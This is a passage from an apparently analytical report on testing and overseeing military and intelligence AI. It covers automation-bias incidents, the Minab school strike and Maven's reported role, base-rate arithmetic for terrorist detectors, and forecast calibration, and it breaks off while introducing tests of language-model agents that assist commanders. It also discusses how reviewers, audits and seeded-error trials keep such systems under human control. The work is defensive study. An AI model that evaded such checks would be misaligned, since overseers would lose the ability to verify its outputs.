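In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in its automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Human failures also contributed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. This is close to what we would expect from the experiments, but a crew that follows such a practice isn't simply showing a personal bias. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. A trial would miss this kind of fault if it let crews ignore their usual procedures.

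Operators can also err by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Testers who count only the system errors that operators catch would not record this kind of mistake.

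The facts of the Gaza case are more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target that a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the person was a man. The magazine, whose sources were six unnamed intelligence officers, also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules.

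Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. That would shift responsibility to the commanders, but it would not show that the reviews worked. Neither side has published how many wrong targets the reviewers caught. Time-stamped records could establish how long each review took, and a trial with deliberately planted errors could show how much a reviewer notices in 20 seconds. Without such evidence, the 20-second review remains an allegation by insiders that the military disputes.

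On 16 September 2026, witnesses raised the same concern before Congress, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They probably spoke at the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none represented the armed forces or a manufacturer. The time budgets and catch rates above support the warning in principle, but they don't measure how often American officers approve targets without checking them properly.

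### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other reports give figures up to about 175. Most of the dead were children. There is strong evidence that American forces fired the missiles. Just Security reports that experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war, and that video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval facility next door. A preliminary US military inquiry also found that American forces were probably responsible, but by late September the government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

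Reports broadly agree that the school building once belonged to an Iranian naval base and that target records still classified it as military. Satellite images show that Iran had walled the school off by 2015 and added separate entrances by early 2016, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database.

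AI's role is much less certain. Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Maven extensively, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people make the final targeting decisions, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports don't establish that the software proposed the school. Asia Times (2026) reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary what role AI had played in selecting targets and when people reviewed its work. That month, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people working with outdated information.

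On 19 September, Bloomberg gave a different account when it described the findings of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. A summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), lists poor intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI among the causes. Officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. As of 23 October, however, the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role was unresolved. The retired general David Petraeus said that day that he believed a person had made the final decision.

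The March and September accounts may both be true. If the database listed the school as a naval building, Maven could have passed that on without any malfunction, and an officer could have approved the strike in good faith. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. The officer and the software would then have relied on the same wrong information, so the officer's approval would have added no protection.

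Staffing may have contributed. Before the war, about 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. If comparing old and new images takes an hour per site, 20 analysts on twelve-hour shifts can cover 240 sites in a day, far fewer than 1,000. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, with more time for each. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, reports that Kelly said he understood Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. No public evidence shows that the other nine people would have caught this error, though checking such sites was close to their job.

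Later reviews have been slow to fill the gaps. KEYT reports that the usual third stage of review after a strike, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Even a thorough inquiry depends on records of what the software did. Central Command's chief technology officer said in 2024 that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from them, according to Airwars. Yet Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* recounts that, when pressed about AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI.

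A trial could have exposed the gap between what Central Command's staff reportedly expected of Maven and what Palantir says it provides. Testers would add several buildings that have changed use to the target database, attach old images to them, and leave the recent images in a separate system that operators can open. They would count how many operators look at the recent images before approving a strike, and ask the others why they didn't. If those operators say they expected the software to warn them, the programme can add a warning, change the training, or require a dated image for every target.

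## Testing prediction systems used by security agencies

Security agencies use prediction software to help them decide whom to investigate, where an attack might happen and what a rival government might do next. Officers may follow or detain someone because of a score, and ministers may mobilise troops or stand them down because of a forecast. The software fires no weapons, so its users don't face the 30-second deadlines of a drone crew. People control such a system if they know how reliable its predictions are, limit what anyone may do because of a prediction, and can withdraw a wrong one before it does harm. Finding out how reliable the predictions are is the hardest part, because plotters and invasions are rare and agencies keep many known cases secret.

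### What agencies try to predict

Some systems make predictions about people. *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (McKendrick, 2019) reported that algorithms already ranked terrorist suspects and routinely assessed the risk posed by airline passengers. It also reported that, before the 2017 bombing of a Manchester concert, an experimental algorithm had picked out the bomber as someone who deserved closer investigation. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many other people the algorithm picked out. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes other possible uses, including spotting employees who may betray secrets and finding foreigners who might agree to become informants.

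Other systems predict events. Some models of terrorist attacks assume that one attack makes another more likely soon afterwards, as happens with burglaries. McKendrick calls their results surprisingly accurate. A project called EMBERS, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, combined news, social media and restaurant bookings to forecast civil unrest and outbreaks of disease. McKendrick is more doubtful about PredictifyMe, a start-up that claimed in 2015 to predict suicide attacks with 72% accuracy, because nobody could check the claim and the company later collapsed. Even a genuine accuracy figure would have meant little by itself, because in a city that suffers one attack in three years, a model that predicts "no attack" every day is right more than 99.9% of the time.

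Agencies also want strategic warning, which means telling leaders about a coming threat early enough for them to respond. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) sorts the available models by how far ahead they predict. Some give each country an instability score for the next few years. Others estimate the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, usually months ahead. Models that predict locations, such as where troops will move next, cover the next few days or weeks.

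Predictions are harder to test than searches, even when agencies use similar software for both. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a neural network that searched 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. It matched the human accuracy of 90% and worked eighty times faster. Testers can check such results because each site either was or wasn't there when the satellite took the picture. They can confirm a prediction that someone will join a plot only after that person has joined, and if the person is arrested first or has a change of mind, they may never learn whether the prediction was right. Most commentators whom Blanchard and Taddeo reviewed doubted that AI could predict events below the level of whole populations.

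### Limiting and withdrawing a score

An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. In 2013, Chicago's police began using a model to identify vulnerable people. According to McKendrick, a highly critical evaluation mainly faulted what the police did after the model had identified them. She argues that a model's output should prompt a person to look more closely and should never count as proof. Someone who knows the model's limits should decide on any intervention.

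An agency could list what its officers may do based on a score alone, such as checking existing records, and what requires other evidence, such as tapping a phone or detaining someone. Auditors could then test compliance by drawing 200 detentions at random and looking for evidence that didn't come from the score. They would have to trace each piece of evidence to its source, because the same prediction can be counted twice. For example, a border officer might write "known high-risk traveller" in a file because of the score, and a colleague might later cite the file as separate evidence.

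Withdrawing a score is the closest equivalent to stopping an attack. Testers could create 100 fictitious travellers, give them high scores, cancel the scores and check every connected database a day later. If seven travellers were still on a partner agency's watch list, the officials who cancelled the scores did not have full control over those scores. Expiry dates would help, because a score that lapses after 90 days does limited damage even if a partner never receives the cancellation. But real suspects' scores would also lapse unless someone renewed them.

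Officials also need to foresee roughly whom a model will flag. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "predictability problem" for the question of how far people can say in advance what an AI system will do. It argues that developers can't account for every source of error, and that even a system without errors may produce correct but unwanted results. For example, a model might learn that people who close their bank accounts and buy one-way tickets are more likely than others to join armed groups abroad. Even if the pattern were real, the model would flag thousands of migrant workers who were going home for good.

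Taddeo and colleagues recommend schemes to certify how predictable a system is, along with audits of the whole human-machine team. A certifier could show trained users 200 new cases and ask them to predict which ones the system will flag. Users who are often wrong probably don't understand the system well enough to notice when it makes mistakes. The audit would also examine the reviewers' instructions, their workload and how they respond to flags.

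To decide how much risk to accept, they would adapt the industrial safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practical". Roughly, an operator keeps adding safeguards until the burden of the next one would far outweigh its benefit. They would accept less risk for higher-stakes decisions, so a model that chooses bags for an X-ray could pass with an error rate that would rule out a model for choosing people to detain. An agency that follows the principle has to record which safeguards it considered and why it rejected some, so a reviewer can dispute those reasons even though "reasonably" is no more exact than "appropriate" in the American policy on weapons.

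### When almost every flag is wrong

People plotting attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 100 plotters, and a detector flags 99% of them (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate).

| | Plotters | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 | about 10,100 |
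| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,900 |
| Population | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flagged person in 102 is a plotter. If a share *p* of the population are plotters, and the detector has sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here *p* is one in 100,000, so the result depends almost entirely on *f*. For half the flagged people to be plotters, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would add one plotter to the list but would not noticeably change the odds.

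An agency might respond by promising that a human will review every flag. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 5,050 hours. Ten analysts who each spend 35 hours a week on nothing else would need more than 14 weeks. If the detector produced a new list of this size every week, the analysts would have about two minutes for each flagged person, which is too short for a proper review, even though the agency would be keeping its promise.

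Even with the full half-hour, reviewers can send forward far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose they recognise 90% of the plotters they see and wrongly pass 5% of innocent people on for surveillance, which would be good by most standards. They would send forward 89 plotters and 500 innocent people, so about 85% of the people under surveillance would have done nothing. Accuracy is a useless measure here too, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would be right 99% of the time.

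Trials of the reviewers have to account for how rare real plotters are. Each reviewer would see one about once in 51 hours of work and could easily come to assume that every flag is false, which is the reverse of automation bias. Testers can add fictitious plotters to the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. These also have to be rare, like seeded errors in targeting software, so a believable trial would have to run for weeks.

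Analysts may find more plotters with a less sensitive detector, because they have more time to review each person it flags. Suppose the agency raises the threshold so that the detector flags only 60 of the 100 plotters but just 1,000 innocent people. The ten analysts then have about 20 minutes for each person on the weekly list. If they recognise 80% of plotters in 20 minutes but only 40% in two, they find 48 plotters with the stricter threshold and 40 with the original one. These recognition rates are invented, and the agency would have to measure the real ones in a trial with analysts. Whatever the rates, the agency should set its threshold and staffing together, and write both into the requirement, along with a minimum time per review.

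McKendrick discusses a real case of the base-rate problem. According to leaked documents, the US National Security Agency's SKYNET program analysed records from 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan, looking for people whose habits resembled those of known terrorist couriers. At a setting that identified half of the known couriers, it reportedly flagged 0.008% of other users. She applies that rate to Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million and estimates that it would wrongly flag some 15,000 people. For the 55 million phones analysed, the same rate gives about 4,400.

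She concludes that the model wasn't effective on its own but showed that innocuous-looking data can have predictive value. Both points are fair. If 100 of the phone users were couriers, a flagged user was about 6,000 times more likely to be a courier than a randomly chosen user, but the chance was still only about 1%. That would be enough reason to look at a file again, but far too weak a basis for an arrest or an air strike.

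Cruder profiles do worse. McKendrick calculates that fewer than three in 10,000 male converts to Islam in Britain had a terrorism conviction, and that more than 90% of the people convicted were not in that group. Watching all the converts would therefore have intruded on thousands of innocent men and missed most of the terrorists.

### Testing accuracy with few known cases

Testers usually measure a detector's sensitivity by running it on known cases that its developers kept out of the training data, but there are too few plotters for this to prove much. If the detector flags all ten plotters in a test set, its sensitivity could still plausibly be as low as 74%, by the same reasoning that applies to a run of successful stop commands. To support a claim of 99%, it would have to flag about 300 plotters without a miss. The imaginary country has only 100, so nobody could show in a single year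 that its detector was as good as the example assumed.

Known plotters are an unusual group because the authorities caught them. A model that learns from their habits may be good at finding careless plotters but poor at finding careful ones. McKendrick considers it impossible to list definitive signs of involvement in terrorism, because people play many roles in it and take many routes into them. Terrorists also change their tactics fairly quickly.

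Agencies can better estimate how many plotters a model misses by checking it against cases that were discovered in other ways. Suppose informants and members of the public exposed 20 plotters last year, in investigations that didn't use the model. If the model had already flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity was probably around 60%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The estimate is sound only if informants and the model don't tend to find the same kind of plotter. Checking a random sample of unflagged people would avoid this problem but would be impractical, since investigators would have to examine millions of innocent people to find one missed plotter.

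The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because almost everyone is innocent, but the overall rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a minority of one million people has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and the other nine million have a rate of 0.056%. Each group then accounts for about 5,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but a person in the minority is about nine times as likely to face a wrongful investigation. McKendrick cites a similar disparity in American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. She wants evaluators to report results for each subgroup, and testers should not accept an overall figure alone.

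A model's predictions can also lead to the collection of data that seems to confirm them. Police who patrol an area because a model rated it as dangerous will record more crime there, and the model will then rate the area as even more dangerous. The same may happen with people, because an agency that watches someone closely is more likely to find something suspicious. Testers can limit this effect by judging the model against outcomes that don't depend on extra surveillance, such as an attack or a confession, and by comparing flagged people with others who were watched just as closely for a different reason.

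It also matters who tests a system. A 2013 review of tools for assessing offenders in the United States, which McKendrick quotes, found that researchers had typically validated each tool in only one or two American studies, often conducted by the tool's developers. Many commercial systems improve by adjusting themselves as they run, so the model in use is no longer the one that testers approved. McKendrick would have agencies update their models in steps and check each new version, though she accepts that this may slow their response to an enemy who adapts.

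### Back-testing and scoring forecasts

Testers can back-test a model that forecasts coups and invasions by giving it only the information available before a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest asking whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Arab Spring, given what analysts knew then.

Famous disasters are a poor test on their own because a model that warned of war every week would have predicted all of them. Testers also need crises that came to nothing, and Balakrishnan and colleagues propose including conflicts that could have happened but didn't. The hard part is limiting the system to information available at the time. Databases often contain corrections made years later, and a language model's training data may be recent enough to include how each crisis ended. Telling the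 model to forget the outcome won't help, so testers need either a model trained only on text from before the crisis or questions about events that haven't happened yet.

Forecasts avoid this problem if someone records them in advance, with a date and an exact definition of what would count. For example, "at least 50 deaths in political violence in the capital before 1 July, according to a named database" avoids the arguments that "unrest in the capital by summer" would cause. Once the date has passed, an evaluator can score the forecast even if the model's workings are secret.

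Forecasts should be calibrated, which means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If a model gives 200 events a 20% chance, about 40 should occur, and any number from 29 to 51 would be consistent with good calibration. With only ten such forecasts, any number from zero to four would be consistent with it. A single forecast can rarely prove a model wrong, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen.

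Calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about particular countries. Suppose five of 100 countries have a coup in a given year. A forecaster who gives every country a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide where to send diplomats. A second forecaster gives eight countries a 50% chance and the rest about 1%, and coups occur in four of those eight and one of the others. The second forecaster is also calibrated but is far more useful for deciding where to send diplomats.

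The Brier score reflects this difference. For each forecast, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the stated probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The uniform forecaster scores 0.0475 and the discriminating one about 0.030, which is 37% lower. A test should require a minimum improvement over a simple forecast, such as the uniform one or "the same as last year", because all forecasters get low scores when events are rare.

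A model's test results depend partly on what it is compared with. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts that Denmark will be stable in two years' time and Niger won't. Policymakers will say that they knew that already. A test with many easy countries would make the model look better than it is. Testers should concentrate on cases where experts disagree, and compare the model with analysts who used the same information and a structured method. Balakrishnan and colleagues point to a competition called ViEWS, which compared models of conflict in Africa, but they also note that developers measure performance inconsistently, which makes different systems hard to compare.

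They set a lower standard for the middle phase of their plan, in which analysts would compare the results of many separate models, large and small. They say these models need only be thought-provoking, not accurate. That standard may be fine for a brainstorming aid, but it is risky for a warning system, because it gives testers no grounds to fail a model, and an analyst may give a vivid scenario more weight than it deserves.

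Warnings are hard to evaluate because acting on them can change the outcome. If a government moves troops because of a forecast and the rival backs down, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Evaluators can partly address this by recording the government's response and scoring intermediate predictions, such as whether the rival would move fuel and field hospitals to the border, but they can't know what would have happened without the warning.

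Secrecy limits how many people can take part in a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of an event. Participants need to see what others think, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers very hard to reconcile with rules that restrict each secret to a few people. Agency staff also cannot bet real money inside the agency, though markets outside sport are more accurate when traders use cash. A private log of forecasts is less elegant but works under the existing rules, since an evaluator with the right clearance can score it.

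### Holding machines to the standards for analysts

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required American intelligence reports to follow proper analytic methods, and the Director of National Intelligence set out nine standards for human analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change in their conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) proposes holding machine output to the same standards.

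Each product would carry a label, modelled on the nutrition facts on food packaging, with figures such as the system's uncertainty and completeness. Results would use the fixed vocabulary of intelligence reports, in which "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Testers could then check whether events happen as often as these terms imply. A system that rates 300 events as "likely" would fail if only 90 of them, or 30%, happened.

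The vocabulary would also improve lists of suspects. A person the imaginary detector flags has about a 1% chance of being a plotter, which is at the bottom of the lowest band, "almost no chance". An officer who reads that phrase will probably treat the person differently from an officer who reads "high risk", although both phrases describe the same result.

Other standards are harder to apply to a machine, such as the requirement that analysts argue clearly and logically. To meet it, Blasch and colleagues suggest either building interpretable models or adding an explanation afterwards. An explanation added afterwards may be clear and logical without describing how the model reached its result. Testers can check this by changing the factor that the explanation names. If the explanation attributes a high score to a traveller's route, but the score stays the same when testers change the route,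 the explanation is wrong. The directive governs analytic products, so it may never apply to a score that goes straight to a border officer's screen.

AI can also help analysts meet the standards. Since 2023, the US intelligence community's research agency has run a program called REASON. According to *LLMs to Fill the Void*, it points analysts to evidence they have overlooked, including evidence against their view, and checks their logic. Testers could give two groups of analysts the same flawed draft and see whether the group with the software corrects more of the mistakes. A software error does less damage here than a wrong score would, because the analyst still makes the judgment.

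The White House's memorandum of June 2026, the newer American text, required intelligence chiefs to submit standard testing methods by a deadline that passed in October at the latest. Of the qualities it lists for assurance, only "reliability" could plausibly cover false alarms or calibration, so whether the memorandum covers them depends on how the agencies interpret that word.

British analysts follow the Common Analytical Standards, which grew out of an official review of the intelligence failures before the Iraq war. The standards require their work to be rigorous, objective, auditable and comprehensive, among other things. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agency which declines to use AI may breach the requirement to be comprehensive by missing patterns in data that no person has time to read. Britain's data protection law, with some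 exceptions, generally bars intelligence services from relying on automation alone for decisions that significantly affect someone. However, a cursory human review might be enough to satisfy this rule.

Britain's joint intelligence staff and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute to study how analysts should explain the uncertainty of AI-derived intelligence to ministers and senior officials. The researchers spoke to 30 people, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received made-up results from an AI classifier during a simulated threat to an election. The officials examined these results more sceptically than they would other intelligence, and trusted AI more to spot events than to explain causes. They would use its output to start an investigation, but wanted confirmation from other sources before taking drastic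 action.

This is encouraging, though the officials knew that researchers were watching and that the election was imaginary. The exercise also recorded what made the officials feel confident, which isn't the same as what would help them decide well.

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying technical detail as it passes from analysts to officials. Analysts would see error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two judgments, about the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would feed into the usual language of an intelligence report. Anyone who asked could see the technical detail, and officials could have a short expert briefing before a major decision.

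A single rating suits busy ministers, but it could mislead them about rare events. The detector in the example catches 99% of plotters and might do so consistently. That seems to justify high confidence, but 99% of its flags are wrong. The rating should therefore depend on how often a flag is correct in the population where the agency will use the system. Researchers could test the wording by telling some officials that a detector "is 99% accurate" and others that "about one in 100 people it flags is a plotter", then asking both groups whom they would detain.

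Hughes and colleagues also recommend a formal accreditation programme. It would set minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known bias, while each organisation would check that a system suits its own problem. This division makes sense because base rates differ so much between problems. A model good at finding missile sites in satellite pictures may be useless for finding a plotter in a city.

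### Whether forecasts should guide policy

Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that even the most capable AI won't end intelligence surprises, because of the limits of the data and the nature of AI reasoning. He also argues that AI can't substitute for strategic decisions, and he objects to describing AI as a single great oracle.

In their work on strategic warning, Balakrishnan and colleagues found in April 2025 that no system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, though they expected the technology to change quickly. One reason was a shortage of examples. Most conflict datasets held a few dozen or a few hundred cases, and the researchers wanted tens of thousands. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can learn about cyclones from thousands of ordinary storms. The other reason was that individuals can change the course of events on impulse. A Tunisian fruit seller whom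 no model was tracking triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. More computing power alone won't reveal a decision that a leader hasn't yet made.

The meaning of a probability is also unclear for an event that happens once. The Lowy Institute observes that people learn to trust the odds in cards and dice because they see the outcomes repeat. Invasions of the same country under the same conditions rarely happen often enough for anyone to measure their frequency. Evaluators can address this problem by pooling different questions, but a forecaster who is calibrated over 200 questions about elections and exchange rates may still be badly wrong about a nuclear crisis.

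Balakrishnan and colleagues mention reports that a company called Rhombus Power used AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that an American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks. One correct warning of an invasion is weak evidence unless the company also discloses how many of the invasions it predicted never happened. For frequent events such as insurgent attacks, evaluators can count correct predictions and false alarms, which would be much better evidence.

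Defenders of forecasting can answer that governments predict anyway. A minister who ignores every formal forecast still acts on a guess, which nobody scores for accuracy. According to Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths*, forecasting has a long tradition in the US intelligence community and the Department of Defense, and the State Department more recently created a Center for Analytics to use large datasets. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, reports that new forecasting methods have outperformed even highly trained intelligence analysts. It says that much of the research is immature, but that small gains in accuracy could matter a great deal when a single decision has enormous consequences.

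Brenner's objection does not rule out more modest uses. Balakrishnan and colleagues see most promise in tracking the conditions that make conflict more likely and in quickly working out what might follow a shock. They compare this to a forest fire, where analysts would measure the dry wood and predict the fire's path without claiming to know when someone will strike a match. Testers can assess both uses, for example by checking whether conflict broke out more often in the places a model rated as most at risk.

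How accurate a forecast must be depends on what a government would do with it. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose it costs £2 million to send a ship that could evacuate citizens from a port, and being caught without one would cost £100 million. Sending the ship is worthwhile if the probability of needing it is above 2%, so a rough forecast is good enough. A pre-emptive attack kills people and may start the war it was meant to prevent, so a government would need to be almost certain before launching one, and a forecast of a leader's intentions is unlikely to justify that certainty. This is a strong reason to use forecasts for preparations that a government can reverse, and to require independent evidence before it takes any irreversible action.

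Better forecasts might also change the risk of war. *A Framework of Prediction Technologies*, an exploratory forum post with no quantitative model, considers how they could change the costs of fighting and the private information each side holds, which affects the chance of a peace agreement. If both sides could see the likely result of a war, they would have less reason to fight it. But if only one side had a good forecast, it might attack while it had the advantage. Testing the software's accuracy wouldn't show which of these would happen.

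### What outside overseers can inspect

People whom a model wrongly flags rarely find out, so they can do little of the checking themselves. In Britain, they can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance. McKendrick notes that the tribunal has ruled against the government, but that it holds some proceedings in secret and that critics find its remedies limited and hard for the public to use. The EU's AI Act and data protection law offer less help than they might because both contain exemptions for national security.

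Official overseers can see much more. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose staff inspect the British agencies, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament have access to secret material. In the United States, the agencies' inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress do similar work. All of them can ask for useful evidence without understanding every detail of a neural network.

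| Record to request | What overseers can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Validation report | Sensitivity, false alarms in each subgroup, and who ran the tests | Plotters whom nobody has ever identified |
| Review log | Flags per analyst, time per review, and how often analysts rejected a flag | Whether the analyst was thinking |
| Log of dated forecasts | Calibration, and improvement over a simple rival | What would have happened without a warning |
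| Case files | Whether officers had independent evidence before they acted | Harm in cases that officers didn't record |
| Cancelled scores | How soon every partner agency deleted them | Copies outside the connected systems |

Overseers can also run tests instead of relying on records. They could send fictitious files through the system without telling the reviewers, or choose 100 flagged people at random and have a separate team review them again. If the two teams often disagree, the reviews depend heavily on who does them.

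Courts have sometimes asked for this kind of evidence. McKendrick describes a German operation to find terrorist "sleeper cells" by matching people's religion and other fixed characteristics against several databases. Germany's constitutional court ruled it unlawful because the authorities had not identified a specific threat and had chosen the characteristics from impressions of earlier attacks rather than rigorous evidence. McKendrick argues more broadly that laws on bulk data mainly cover who may collect and see it, and barely address how agencies may use it. A judge could therefore approve access to millions of phone records without learning the false-alarm rate of the model that will search them.

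McKendrick proposes giving agencies wider access to data in return for stricter control over how they use it. Software would do the first stage of analysis and immediately delete most records, so that no person saw them. Agencies could run only approved models on the data, and analysts couldn't search it freely for other purposes. Overseers could verify this from access logs. The proposal depends on the claim that automated analysis intrudes less than a human reader, which many people would reject. McKendrick acknowledges that people who feel constantly watched may stop speaking freely, and that governments tend to find new uses for data they already hold. New York's police, for example, installed a network of cameras and sensors to counter terrorism but have seldom used it for that.

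She also thinks that agencies could publish some measures of overall performance without endangering their work. For example, an airport might announce that its model had halved the number of travellers taken aside for a search. A terrorist would learn little from that figure, whereas a list of the signs that trigger a search would show exactly what to avoid. Sensitivity is riskier to publish, since a plotter may be encouraged to read that a detector misses 40% of plotters. An agency could give that number to its overseers in secret and publish the false-alarm rate, the number of people flagged and the average length of a review. The public could then calculate, as in the example above, how much time each flagged person received.

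## Testing language-model agents that assist commanders

A risk score or a forecast is a single answer that testers can compare with what happened. An agent that assists a commander may take fifty steps before it answers, and any of them can go wrong. It may also keep a record of what it did last week and behave differently because of it. Most published test methods suit software that neither takes many steps nor keeps a record of earlier work.

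### What an agent adds to a model

A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. An agent combines a model with other software that gives it memory, tools and a way to plan. This software gives the model a goal, carries out the step the model proposes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. Tools let the agent search a database, query a sensor or send a message, and memory lets it keep information between sessions. It can also delegate parts of the work to other agents, called subagents.

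Suppose an officer asks which ships could reach a strait by dawn. A model alone could answer only from its training and the text in its prompt. An agent could look up the ships' positions, find that two of the positions are six hours old, request a new radar sweep, and have a subagent calculate the fuel needed. The next morning, it might use a saved list of the ships it had ruled out and exclude them again, even if they had since refuelled.

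Long chains of steps leave more room for error. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one wrong step spoils the result, an agent that takes 50 steps succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). Real agents sometimes repair their own mistakes and sometimes build on them, so testers have to run the whole task to find the success rate because they can't work it out from the separate steps.

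### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced a large project of this kind in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with three regional commands. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. The project builds on Palantir's work on Maven.

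The Department of Defense says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but its announcement gives no criteria for the tests. The directive, guidebook and test manual described earlier don't supply them either, because none of them covers language-model software that only advises people. The promise is therefore closer to a principle than to a requirement that Agent Network could fail.

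Testers will also have to deal with agents other than Agent Network. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence official from outside the project, who described enthusiasm for letting staff across the department build their own agents. The official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is one unnamed person's view, but the difficulty is plausible, because a test office with the capacity to examine ten systems a year could not keep up with hundreds that staff officers build themselves.

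### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* how much confidence existing tests can justify in language-model agents that assist commanders. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if it was a distinct test activity, described in enough detail to identify what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. The researchers then worked out what each method assumes about the system under test, and held about a dozen interviews to put the findings in context. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

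| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
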